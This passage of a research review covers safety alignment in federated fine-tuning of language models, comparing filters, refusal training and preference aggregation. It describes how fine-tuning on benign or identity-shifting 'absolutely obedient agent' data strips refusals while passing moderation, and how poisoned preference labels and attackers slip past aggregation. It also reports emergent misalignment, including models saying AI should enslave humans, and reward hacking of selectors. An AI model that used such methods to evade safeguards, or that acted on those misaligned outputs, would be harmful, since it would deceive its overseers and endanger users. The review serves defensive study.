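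A company that trains centrally can read, filter and test such text before training, and can search it for the cause if the model misbehaves. The operator of a federated server can't do any of this. Hospitals and banks that take part in federated training can at least inspect their own records, but if the data is on people's phones, only each phone's owner may read it.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

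A chat model can lose part of its safety alignment even when its new training data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each model answered 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that received the most harmful grade. The figures before fine-tuning differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

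| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |

Harmful examples reduced safety far more than ordinary ones, but a single pass through an ordinary dataset still made both models noticeably less safe. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further.

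Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out harmless requests, such as writing something funny about cats. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on these examples, its answers to up to 87.3% of the test instructions received the highest harmfulness rating. This was a deliberate attack, but it shows that training on text can make a model less safe even when a filter would find nothing harmful in that text.

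Later studies confirm the effect on other data. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models became easier to push into harmful answers after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code, and easier still when the data included some harmful samples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which the most damaging benign examples contained lists, bullet points or mathematical formats, which a toxicity filter would not remove.

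*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations of why training on ordinary data can make a model less safe. One is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that learns from ordinary data to begin every answer helpfully may become less likely to begin with a refusal. Federated instruction tuning trains the model on such data in every round, so some loss of safety is likely even if every client's text is harmless.

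### Narrow training with broad effects

Harmful data can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the resulting version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and they don't yet know how it spreads from one task to another.

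*FedDetox* gives vulnerable code as an example of innocent private data. A group of software companies could have a lot of it, and a hate speech filter would not remove it.

Emergent misalignment probably requires a large share of bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models on 6,000 samples and varied the proportion that were wrong or malicious. Misaligned answers appeared once that proportion reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, and few ordinary clients would hold that much. However, at 5%, when the model still passed every test, it already showed an internal pattern of activity associated with the misbehaviour.

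A model that passes the tests may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful recipes for fish dishes and the rest were good recipes for other dishes. The models gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but they gave some when the questions included cues related to the harmful recipes. These answers became more common as the proportion of harmful recipes rose. A server operator who tested only the finished model would have to guess which cues to try without having seen the data.

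The amount of harmful text also does not reliably predict the damage. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses *training data attribution*, which estimates how much each training sample contributed to a behaviour. Training on one selection of 5% of the harmful samples produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% produced only 20%. A central developer could use this method to find and remove the worst samples, but a federated server cannot simply run it because the method needs access to the samples.

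### A small classifier on each client

The most direct remedy is to filter the text where it is stored. Filters vary widely in quality. When Qi and colleagues ran moderation tools on 100 plainly harmful answers in 2023, OpenAI's tool flagged 21 of them and a small open classifier called Detoxify flagged 27, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. Phones cannot run a model that large, so the Tokyo researchers trained a small classifier to imitate a large one:

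1. They collected more than 14,000 prompts, 60% harmless and 40% harmful. Most of the harmful ones came from two public datasets, and they wrote a few themselves.
2. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, estimated how likely each prompt was to be unsafe. Where it missed a harmful prompt, the researchers corrected the label.
3. They trained MobileBERT, a model with 25 million parameters, to match both the correct labels and the large classifier's probabilities. The probabilities carry extra information, because a prompt rated 0.55 is a closer call than one rated 0.99. This technique is called *knowledge distillation*.
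4. The server sends the small classifier to every client, which uses it to score each prompt before training. The client flags any prompt whose score exceeds a set threshold.
5. The client keeps each flagged prompt but changes what the model learns from it. A stock refusal becomes the preferred response, and the original answer becomes the rejected one.

The clients then train with direct preference optimisation. For a flagged prompt, the loss is

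−log σ(β × [log(p(refusal) / p₀(refusal)) − log(p(original) / p₀(original))])

where p is the probability that the current model gives a response, p₀ is the probability before training, β sets how far the model may move, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more probable or the original answer becomes less so.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that might fit on a phone. Ten clients held about 16,000 prompts in total, 40% of them harmful. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked two clients to train rank-8 LoRA adapters. In the table, a *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. All figures are percentages.

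| | Original model | Trained without the remedy | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: harmful requests that succeeded | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Role-playing jailbreaks that succeeded | 83.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive jailbreaks that succeeded | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| Safe requests fully answered | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.7 | 53.5 | 55.4 |
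| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |

The remedy restored most of the model's lost tendency to refuse direct harmful requests, and the model did not start refusing safe ones. On TruthfulQA, however, a model trained on only the benign data scored 45.8, so the remedy recovered less than half of the points lost to the harmful data. The claim in *FedDetox* that general usefulness does not suffer is therefore too strong. The model was still easy to jailbreak, but so was the original.

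Most of the benefit came from teaching refusals. Discarding the flagged samples lowered the success rate of AdvBench requests by about 5 points, to 25.6%, while replacing the answers lowered it by about 17 points. The researchers explain that a model never trained on harmful requests doesn't learn what to refuse. The classifier may also have missed many harmful samples, or the benign data may have weakened the model by itself. The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

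Qi and colleagues had found something similar when they mixed refusals into the training data. When they added 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers rated most harmful fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When they added 500 refusals to the Alpaca dataset, it fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. Neither mixture made the model as safe as it had been before fine-tuning.

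The harmful data in the Tokyo experiment differed considerably from ordinary private text. Part of it came from a dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers. The researchers swapped the marks, so each of these samples directly trains the model to prefer a harmful answer. Messages that contain a slur or describe despair don't train the model this way, and 40% is a very high share for people who mean no harm. The simulated clients' data was more like that of the attackers in Ye and colleagues' experiments. The results suggest that the remedy works against a severe version of the problem, but they provide little evidence of how common or serious the problem is on real phones.

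### Revising answers by written principles

A server can also repair the shared model without touching the clients' data. Noh and Baek (2025), in *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, combined a filter on the clients with *constitutional AI* on the server. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the results. Noh and Baek used it in three stages:

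- The model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. It then criticises its answer and writes a better one.
- The model trains on the prompts paired with the rewritten answers.
- The model trains on preference pairs, with the rewritten answer preferred and the first answer rejected.

The server did this training at the end of every round, so clients never received an unrepaired model. A full pass over the data would have added 80 minutes to each round on four data-centre graphics processors, so the server ran only 50 training steps, which took 3.2 minutes. Over 50 rounds, these steps took 160 minutes in total, slightly more than the 140 minutes federated averaging took.

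Twenty clients fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on 1,000 samples each, about 30% of them harmful. The harmful answers included controversial statements that might come up in response to an everyday question, such as whom to vote for. The table gives the results with FedAvg. Here a higher AdvBench score means a safer model, and HHH measures how often the model picks the better of two answers.

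| | AdvBench | HHH | MT-Bench (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Federated training, no remedy | 72.5 | 49.3 | 2.7 |
| With the filter | 81.2 | 51.8 | 2.4 |
| With constitutional AI | 96.2 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| With both | 96.3 | 63.7 | 6.1 |

Constitutional AI had a far larger effect than the filter, and once it was in place, the filter added almost nothing on AdvBench. On HHH, the filter added 6.4 points with FedAvg but only 1.3 with SCAFFOLD. These figures only weakly support Noh and Baek's claim that the two methods are complementary.

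The experiment has no run with only the acceptable samples. Federated training cut helpfulness from 6.8 to 2.7, so the dataset seems to have been poor training material in general, and the harmful answers may not have caused all of the lost safety. The server's prompts also came from the same dataset as the clients' text, whereas the operator of a real server would have to guess what the clients' harmful text was about.

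The filter, Llama Guard 3, at first caught only 0.5% of the harmful answers, or about 30 out of 6,000, probably because it had been trained to detect other kinds of harm. After Noh and Baek trained it on 20,000 labelled answers from the same dataset, it caught 73.7%. But only 56.7% of what it flagged was harmful, so it also removed roughly 3,400 of the 14,000 acceptable answers. They could measure these errors because they had the clients' data and its labels. In a real network, nobody could have discovered that the original filter missed nearly all the harmful answers.

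### Scoring text against a trusted set

A filter also needs a threshold, and in OpenFedLLM Ye and colleagues left open how to set it. In *Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) proposed using ten trusted samples to set one threshold for all clients. The server scores these samples and sends the average score to the clients, which score their own samples the same way and drop any that fall below the average.

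They compared several ways of scoring samples. *Perplexity* measures how poorly the model predicts a text. *Conditional probability* compares how probable an answer is with and without its question. For example, "twice a day" should be much more likely after a question about a dose. A third method estimates how much a sample would improve the model's results on a small public test set, and a fourth uses the sample as an example in the model's prompt.

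The test used 20 clients with medical questions and answers, some of which the researchers had cut short, stripped of key terms or replaced with wrong information. When the data was divided evenly, training on all of it gave an average score of 34.8% on medical knowledge tests, and training on only the good samples gave 44.0%. Filtering by conditional probability gave 44.3%, as good as a perfect filter, while filtering by perplexity gave only 36.2%. When data quality varied across clients, filtering by perplexity gave 37.4%, below the 39.6% without filtering.

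These scores measure quality, not harm. A clear, accurate answer to a request for a weapon would probably score well, and a distressed person's badly spelled message would probably score poorly. The method in *Data Quality Control in Federated Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), in which clients rank samples by how well the answer fits the instruction and train on the best ones first, has the same limitation. A network could use trusted samples to set the threshold of a safety classifier, but they would have to represent every language and community in the network, and ten samples would not be enough.

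### Errors across dialects and languages

Safety classifiers make more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters for pretraining data also disproportionately remove African American English.

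Sabadin and colleagues then tested five open systems on hate-speech cases that native speakers had written or checked in eleven languages. The table covers three of them. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmless cases that the system flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful cases without slurs or swearing that it missed.

| | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion |
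|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Spanish | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
| Polish | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

The larger Qwen3Guard model did better than the small model in most languages, but it missed even more hate speech in Arabic and Hindi. Using a larger classifier would therefore widen the gap between languages. The small model also flagged about two-thirds of the cases in which someone quoted hate speech to oppose it, and about half of the cases in which people used a slur for their own group in a friendly way.

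These rates overstate the errors a phone would make on everyday messages. By design, the test uses harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and the developers built all three systems to judge requests to chatbots. The first two authors work for a company that builds safety systems, so they have an interest in showing that existing ones are inadequate. But the differences between languages are large, and MobileBERT is 24 times smaller than the smallest model in the table. *FedDetox* reports no results by language or dialect.

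A central developer could find such errors by reading what the filter removed, but a federated operator would see nothing unusual if clients in one community lost a quarter of their samples. Replacing answers with refusals could make this worse, since each false alarm would train the model to refuse people who write in that dialect.

### Sensitive text that is worth keeping

Some of the most valuable private text is about harmful subjects. Psychiatric notes describe suicidal thoughts, poison centres discuss lethal doses, and lawyers' files quote threats. Organisations would join a federated network because public text covers these subjects badly. A general-purpose filter may therefore remove the text they most wanted the model to learn from.

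The classifier in *FedDetox* checks only the prompt. If a nurse asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous and a pharmacist gives a careful answer, the client may flag the question, substitute a refusal and train the model to avoid the pharmacist's answer. Discarding the sample instead would do less damage here, although it worked less well on the harmful data in the experiment. The filter Noh and Baek used also checks the answer, so it could in principle distinguish good advice from bad, but it has as many parameters as the model they were training, which makes it too large for phones.

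The trained model in the Tokyo experiment still answered 94.4% of safe requests on XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous. This is reassuring about over-refusal in general, but the experiment did not test what happens when clients hold a lot of legitimate text about self-harm or violence, because its benign training data came from a public set of ordinary instructions.

A hospital can work around this by having staff read the flagged records and decide which to keep, and by adapting the filter to medical language. Phone owners could review their own flagged messages, but few people would want to spend time rereading harmful things they had written.

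### Checking that a client ran the filter

The server sends out the classifier but has no direct evidence that clients use it. The app that does the training can run the filter automatically, and most owners would never interfere, so the main dangers with ordinary users are faults and outdated software. An attacker would switch the filter off, so filtering on the client does not protect against deliberate poisoning.

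The server could check the updates for signs of harmful training, using a probe like the one Tao and colleagues designed. They trained it to recognise clients whose data was entirely harmful. A phone with a few abusive messages among thousands of ordinary ones would presumably produce a much fainter signal.

Trusted hardware offers a stronger check. In a system like Google's, the approved program could filter each uploaded sample before training on it. Anyone could then verify that the filter ran, and phones would not have to run it. Neither *FedDetox* nor Noh and Baek tried this, but the basic design seems to allow it.

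The server could then use a larger classifier too. Llama Guard 3 checked about 1,000 samples a minute on one data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, checking one sample from each of the 17.8 million phones in Google's Japanese run would take one processor about 300 hours, which a large company could easily afford. But the processor would also have to be protected, and few graphics processors are.

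Attestation proves which program ran, but not that it judged the text correctly. An attacker could still upload invented text that passes the filter. Ordinary users might also be unable to see what the filter removes, because Google's design lets engineers keep this kind of code secret. Publishing the filter would let outsiders test it for bias, but would also help attackers find text that gets through.

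The program could report how often it flags text in each language, with enough noise for differential privacy. An operator who learned that the filter flagged 20% of samples in Hindi and 2% in English would have reason to investigate, but wouldn't know whether the filter was wrong. To find out, someone has to read examples and judge them. The operator could ask volunteers to share messages, or pay native speakers to write test cases, as the creators of the hate-speech tests did. Volunteers will probably hold back their most sensitive messages, which are the ones the filter is most likely to get wrong.

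## Conflicting preferences in one shared model

People who use the same chatbot disagree about what makes an answer good. Some want blunt advice and others want caution, and views on religion, medicine and politics vary by country. In federated preference training, clients supply judgements about which of two answers is better, and one model learns from all of them. When clients disagree, how the server combines their updates determines whose judgement the model follows.

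### Preference training in OpenFedLLM

For preference training in OpenFedLLM, Ye and colleagues had each client train an adapter by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO compares the model with a *reference model*, a copy frozen before preference training and used by every client in every round. This comparison keeps the model from moving too far from what it already does well.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Each experiment used one of two public datasets, split randomly among five clients, and the server picked two clients in each of 100 rounds. UltraFeedback has 62,000 comparisons that mainly reward helpfulness, and HH-RLHF has 161,000 about helpfulness and harmlessness. The first three columns of results come from HH-RLHF.

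| | Harmlessness test (HHH), % | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench), % | Helpfulness (MT-Bench) | Helpfulness after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.2 | 15.6 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| One client alone | 74.1 | 31.3 | 4.10 | 4.35 |
| FedAvg | 75.9 | 39.0 | 4.20 | 4.52 |
| FedProx | 72.4 | 19.2 | 4.12 | 4.46 |
| SCAFFOLD | 75.9 | 44.8 | 4.22 | 4.16 |
| FedAvgM | 77.6 | 42.9 | 4.22 | 4.39 |

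FedAvg beat the lone client on all four measures. The gain in refusals is substantial, though even the best model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. The gain on HHH is tiny. The scores are consistent with a 58-question test on which FedAvg got one more question right than the lone client. On UltraFeedback, SCAFFOLD scored 4.16, below the lone client's 4.35, although Ye and colleagues write that every federated algorithm consistently beat local training there.

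The data was split randomly among the five clients, so they all had the same mix of opinions. The experiment therefore shows that clients who agree can train together. Ye and colleagues list conflicting preferences as an open problem.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose 70% of clients prefer answer A to a question and 30% prefer answer B. A standard preference model scores both answers and converts the difference d, A's score minus B's, into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that a person prefers A. The best fit to these clients is a probability of 0.7, so d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The 70/30 split can still be recovered from d, but a chat model that always gives the higher-scoring answer gives everyone A, including the 30% who prefer B.

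DPO can have much the same effect without using separate scores. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and training minimizes the loss, the odds of A over B become (0.7/0.3)^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. At β = 1 the odds are 7 to 3, matching the split among clients. At β = 0.1 they are about 4,800 to 1.

A shared model can learn to answer each kind of person differently, without compromise, if the language or wording of a question shows which answer the person probably wants. This doesn't work when people ask the same thing in the same words but want different answers.

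FedAvg weights clients by how much data they have, so a minority of clients with more data can also outweigh the majority. Suppose seven clients prefer A and have 100 comparisons each, while three prefer B and have 400 each. The clients who prefer B then supply 1,200 of the 1,900 comparisons, or 63%, although 70% of clients prefer A. Weighting clients equally would correct this on phones, where a client is roughly a person, but among institutions it would give a clinic with 50 patients as much weight as a hospital with 50,000.

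### Grouping clients with similar preferences

One way to keep disagreement visible is to train a separate preference model for each group of like-minded clients. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, proposed a method of this kind called FedBiscuit. Clients do not train the chat model. They train *selectors*, which are language models that read two answers and pick the better one:

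1. Random samples of clients train an odd number of selectors, one after another, so that each turns out slightly different.
2. The server sends all the selectors to every client, and each client reports how well each selector predicts its own judgements. The server assigns clients to the selectors that suit them best, then moves some of them so that the groups are equal in size. It regroups the clients at intervals.
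3. Each group trains its own selector by federated averaging.
4. The chat model writes several answers to prompts that the server holds. The selectors vote on each pair of answers, and the chat model trains on the results by DPO.

The groups preserve disagreement as far as the third step, but the vote then removes it. With three equal groups, clients who make up 30% of the network can fill most of one group, but they lose every vote on which the other two groups agree. Clients who make up 10% would fill less than a third of a group even if the server put them all together, so there may be no selector that reflects their views. The vote is better at its second purpose, which is to limit reward hacking. A chat model trained against one selector may learn to exploit that selector's mistakes, and several selectors are harder to exploit.

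Wu and colleagues compared FedBiscuit with FedBis, which uses a single selector. In the test on summarising Reddit posts, 53 clients each held one paid labeller's judgements, and the score was the percentage of summaries that an automatic judge preferred to human-written ones. In the test on answering general questions, 200 clients held judgements based on Reddit users' votes, and the score was the percentage of answers that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, preferred to GPT-4's answers.

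| | Summaries: Gemma 2B with a 0.5B selector | Summaries: Gemma 2B with a 2B selector | Questions: Gemma 2B | Questions: Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67.3 | 67.3 | 2.40 | 4.80 |
| Clients train the chat model by DPO | 49.0 | 49.0 | 3.28 | 4.98 |
| One selector (FedBis) | 86.7 | 77.3 | 4.58 | 5.25 |
| Three selectors (FedBiscuit) | 78.5 | 83.8 | 4.03 | 5.63 |
| Five selectors (FedBiscuit) | 74.0 | 83.1 | 3.85 | 5.42 |

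Selectors clearly beat direct training on the clients' comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO works best on answers resembling the model's own, and their clients had judged answers from other sources. The benefit of grouping is less clear. On the question task, three selectors beat one in only three of six cases, and most of the differences are close to the margin of error, about 0.3 points.

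Neither task contains much real conflict. Wu and colleagues point out that the labellers who compared summaries met occasionally to agree on standards. The clients in the question task differed mainly in topic. The main results also come from general test sets scored by automatic judges, not from the clients' own preferences. A method meant for people with unusual preferences should be tested on how well it serves them.

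### Predicting the opinions of whole groups

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each group of people, such as the population of a country, as one client. The clients jointly train a small model on the Pew Research Center's global opinion surveys. The model uses some of a group's past answers to predict how its members would divide on a new question. If 70% of a country chose A and 30% chose B, the correct prediction is that same split, so the prediction includes the minority's preference.

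Srewa and colleagues trained the predictor on 60% of the groups and tested it on the rest. The federated predictor matched opinion about 4% better than one trained centrally. It came close to its final loss after 634 rounds, while the central one needed 1,180 passes over the groups, a difference they describe as 46% faster. But every client made six local passes per round, about 3,800 in all, so federated training took roughly three times as much computation. The extra training may explain some of the better score.

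Both methods came close to 1 on a fairness index that equals 1 when every group has the same score. The index is 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. It is not very sensitive to differences between groups. If one group scores 0.9 and another 0.6, c is 0.2 and the index is still 0.96.

PluralLLM predicts opinions but does not train a chat model. The same team trained one in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025). The server's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model answers survey questions, each country's predictor scores the answers, and only the scores go back to the server. Clients never run the large model, which removes the main obstacle to taking part with modest hardware.

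The server has to combine many scores into one. It can take the average, lowest or highest score, or use an adaptive mixture that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. When the model had to estimate how opinion divides, the choice often made little difference. When it had to rank the possible answers, the adaptive mixture in its recommended setting raised the average score to 0.61, from 0.58 under plain averaging. But the worst-off country scored 0.45 under the adaptive mixture and 0.47 under plain averaging, which does not fit the claim that adaptive weights protect the worst-off. The team acknowledges that the Pew surveys may be relatively easy to reconcile.

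The follow-up, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), reports that a revised adaptive rule did better, improving alignment with the worst-off group by up to 28% over averaging, across two surveys and three small models. The server keeps a running score h for each group and sets the group's weight in proportion to e^((1 − h)/0.1), so a group with a score of 0.7 gets 7.4 times the weight of a group with 0.9.

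Such weights give groups an incentive to report scores that are too low. A group that reports every score 0.2 too low, keeping the differences between answers the same, can gain the same sevenfold weight, and the server cannot check the report without the group's data. The experiments also compare the model with PluralLLM's predictions rather than with new human judgements.

A more basic limit is that the model has to give every country the same estimate, because the prompts in the 2025 evaluation ask what "a typical group" would choose without saying which group. If one country splits 90 to 10 on a question and another splits 30 to 70, an even compromise is 60 to 40, which matches neither. Changing the weights moves the compromise towards one country and away from the other.

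### Personalised adapters

A network can avoid the compromise by giving each client or group its own small adapter on top of a shared model. Ye and colleagues suggest this for values as well as specialist subjects. They expect clients to agree on most of what makes an answer helpful and to differ on a smaller set of cultural questions, so the shared model could encode the common preferences and the adapters could encode the differences.

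Safety is harder to control when each client has its own adapter. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, a position paper on preference training spread over many sites, ask how anyone could enforce safety limits across the whole network in that case, but leave the question open. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning made chat models less safe, even when the instructions were harmless. If a personal adapter has a similar effect, the groups whose data contains the fewest refusals will end up with the least safe models.

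Ye, Chai and colleagues repaired the shared model on the server after their attack. That would not help much here, because the client can train its adapter after the repair and does not have to send it back. The client's software could mix refusals into the local data, which reduced but did not eliminate the damage in Qi and colleagues' tests. The refusals would have to be in the group's own language.

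Grouping clients also weakens privacy. FedBiscuit's server sorts clients by which selector best predicts their judgements. If the selectors differ mainly along political or religious lines, a client's group reveals something about that client's politics or religion, even though the server never sees any comparisons. A group's adapter also averages over fewer people than a model for everyone does, so each person is easier to pick out.

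### How noise and clipping affect small groups

Differential privacy limits each client's influence, but people with unusual preferences need more influence per person for the model to reflect their preferences. In the 70/30 example, seven of ten clients prefer A, and p is the preference model's current probability for A. In each step, a client who prefers A pushes p up with strength 1 − p, and a client who prefers B pushes it down with strength p. The pushes balance at p = 0.7, because 7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7. At that point, each client who prefers B pushes more than twice as hard as each client who prefers A, because the model fits their preference less well.

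If the system clips every push at 0.5, the dissenters' total falls from 2.1 to 1.5, while the majority's pushes are unchanged because they are already below the limit. The pushes then balance when 7(1 − p) = 1.5, so p rises to about 0.79. With a limit of 0.1, p rises to about 0.96. Clipping makes the majority look larger than it is, even though the same limit applies to everyone.

Noise also makes it harder for the model to learn habits shared by only a few people. In Gboard's British English training, at least seven phones must push in the same direction to move the sum of a round's updates by one standard deviation of the noise, while a habit common to thousands of phones stands out easily. Training over many rounds helps, because a steady push accumulates faster than random noise. But a guarantee that the model would be nearly the same without any one person also implies that it would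 not be very different without three or four, whatever they had in common.

Jiang and colleagues argue that preference training is especially sensitive to noise because its gradient is the difference between the gradients for two answers, so much of the useful signal can cancel. They conjecture that the number of comparisons each client needs grows with 1/(ε²Δ²), where ε is the privacy budget and Δ measures how clearly the model separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Halving ε would then require four times as many comparisons, which a small community may not have. They have not proved this, and their test used 60 held-out comparisons, too few to settle it. The results rose and fell erratically as the noise increased.

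### Telling a minority from an attacker

Robust aggregation rules can completely remove a minority's influence on the model. In the example with ten clients, the median push always comes from the majority and points towards A, so training continues until the model treats A as certain. A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values has the same result. These rules are designed to exclude attackers in this way, and they have no information that distinguishes three attackers from three honest clients with a minority preference.

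Jiang and colleagues give the example of a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. They argue, without measuring it, that the community's and the attacker's updates could look alike. In the extreme case, a sincere client and an attacker train on the same comparisons with the same software. They then send identical updates, so no statistical test on those updates can tell them apart.

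Statistics can detect a departure from a pattern. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) describes CLAIR, a method for networks in which some clients are "contaminated". It treats an adapter as an input half, which picks out features of the text, and an output half, which determines how the model responds to those features. It counts clients as benign if their input halves nearly agree, however much their output halves differ.

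The server compares clients' models in pairs by subtracting one from the other, which cancels the base model they share and leaves the difference between their adapters. CLAIR then splits the collection of differences into a part that a few common features can explain and a part that only certain pairs contain. It identifies a client as contaminated if the client appears repeatedly in the second part. He et al. prove that the method finds such clients reliably if they differ enough from the rest and the local models are accurate enough. The benign clients then share what they have in common, and each keeps its own way of responding.

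CLAIR tolerates dissent better than a median does. Suppose two clients rely on the same features of a question about alcohol, such as the person's age and religion, but draw opposite conclusions about how to answer. CLAIR keeps both because their input halves agree. For the same reason, an attacker who uses the ordinary features of a harmful request but reverses the response could pass as benign. CLAIR could also label an honest community contaminated because its dialect calls for different features. He and colleagues acknowledge that the label covers clients that are outlying, only weakly related or adversarial. Their experiment used a text-copying task, which does not involve conflicting values.

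A server can identify attackers better with outside information. Tao and colleagues trained a probe on examples of harmful and honest updates, which had to be labelled first, and it detected attackers that general-purpose rules missed. Jiang and colleagues suggest similar aids, such as using a few trusted clients' updates to define a safe region, or checking how a client's preferences rank answers to test prompts whose safe answer is known. They concede that neither solves the underlying problem. They also propose treating any client beyond a set distance from the common pattern as adversarial, so choosing that distance means deciding how much dissent to allow.

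### The case for decentralised alignment

Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that preference training should move out of the developer's data centre by default. They count two arrangements as distributed: federated training, which uses a server, and *decentralised* training, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. They give three arguments for the move.

They argue that a doctor's or lawyer's judgement of an answer can reveal confidential matters, and that laws such as the GDPR make it risky to collect such judgements centrally. These judgements are sensitive, but calling distributed training "architecturally compliant" goes too far, since updates and finished models can both contain personal data. They propose adding secure aggregation and noise, but by their own account noise may weaken preference training, and nobody has yet built secure aggregation into such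 training.

The second argument, about representation, is the most persuasive of the three. Paid annotators are disproportionately English-speaking, Western and well off. A rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh might help train a shared model on judgements it would never hand over. But under FedAvg, a small clinic's preferences would have little weight against those of a large American hospital network. Jiang and colleagues accept this criticism of plain averaging but reply, fairly, that central training usually favours the majority too.

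They also argue that distributed systems scale better and fail more gracefully, because an attacker can corrupt only one contribution. Ye, Chai and colleagues' attack on safety alignment is strong evidence against this, because a few attackers made the whole shared model much less safe and the usual robust aggregation rules restored little of the lost safety. The position paper's own account of minorities and attackers explains why those rules are unreliable.

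The experiment in the appendix tests the narrower technical claim that clients pursue different goals if they measure their progress against different reference models, and that their updates may then cancel. Jiang and colleagues call this *reference drift*. They trained a 16-million-parameter model on 120 comparisons divided among five simulated clients. A DPO loss of about 0.69 means the model has learned nothing.

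| Training method | Approximate final loss |
|---|---|
| Central | 0.42 |
| Decentralised, each client's reference fixed | 0.55 |
| Federated, server resets the reference every four rounds | 0.62 |
| Federated, no coordination of references | 0.68–0.70 |
| Decentralised, neighbours reset their references together | 0.68–0.70 |

Central training clearly performed best. The proposed remedy helped in the federated case, but its counterpart made decentralised training fail, and the best distributed method left the references alone. Ye and colleagues had already avoided drift by giving every client the same fixed reference. Resets also disadvantage minorities, because each one makes the current model the new starting point, and training can then multiply the majority's odds again.

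Jiang and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and it does not address law, representation or resistance to attack. The case for moving preference training to clients depends on the value of judgements that people will not share centrally. The benchmark that Jiang and colleagues propose would make this case much stronger. It would divide clients by language, field or demographic group and report results for the worst-served client, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups, and results for honest clients when 10% of the network is malicious.

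### Who decides which differences to respect

Every safeguard in this area depends on a judgement about which preferences are legitimate. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa and colleagues write that balancing openness to diverse values against limits on harmful ideologies "remains largely unaddressed". A better averaging rule cannot address this problem, because it only combines preferences that have already been judged admissible.

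A community that wants formal language, or advice consistent with its religious diet, is making a request that mainly affects its own members. A client that wants instructions for a bomb, or wants the model to refuse to help members of a certain profession, is making a request that would harm other people. A reasonable starting rule is to let personalised adapters differ on the first kind of request and to have the shared model treat the second kind the same way for every client. Many disputes fall between the two. Frank advice on safer drug use may save lives in one community and look like encouragement in another, and distrust of a hospital may be prejudice or may reflect how that hospital has treated people.

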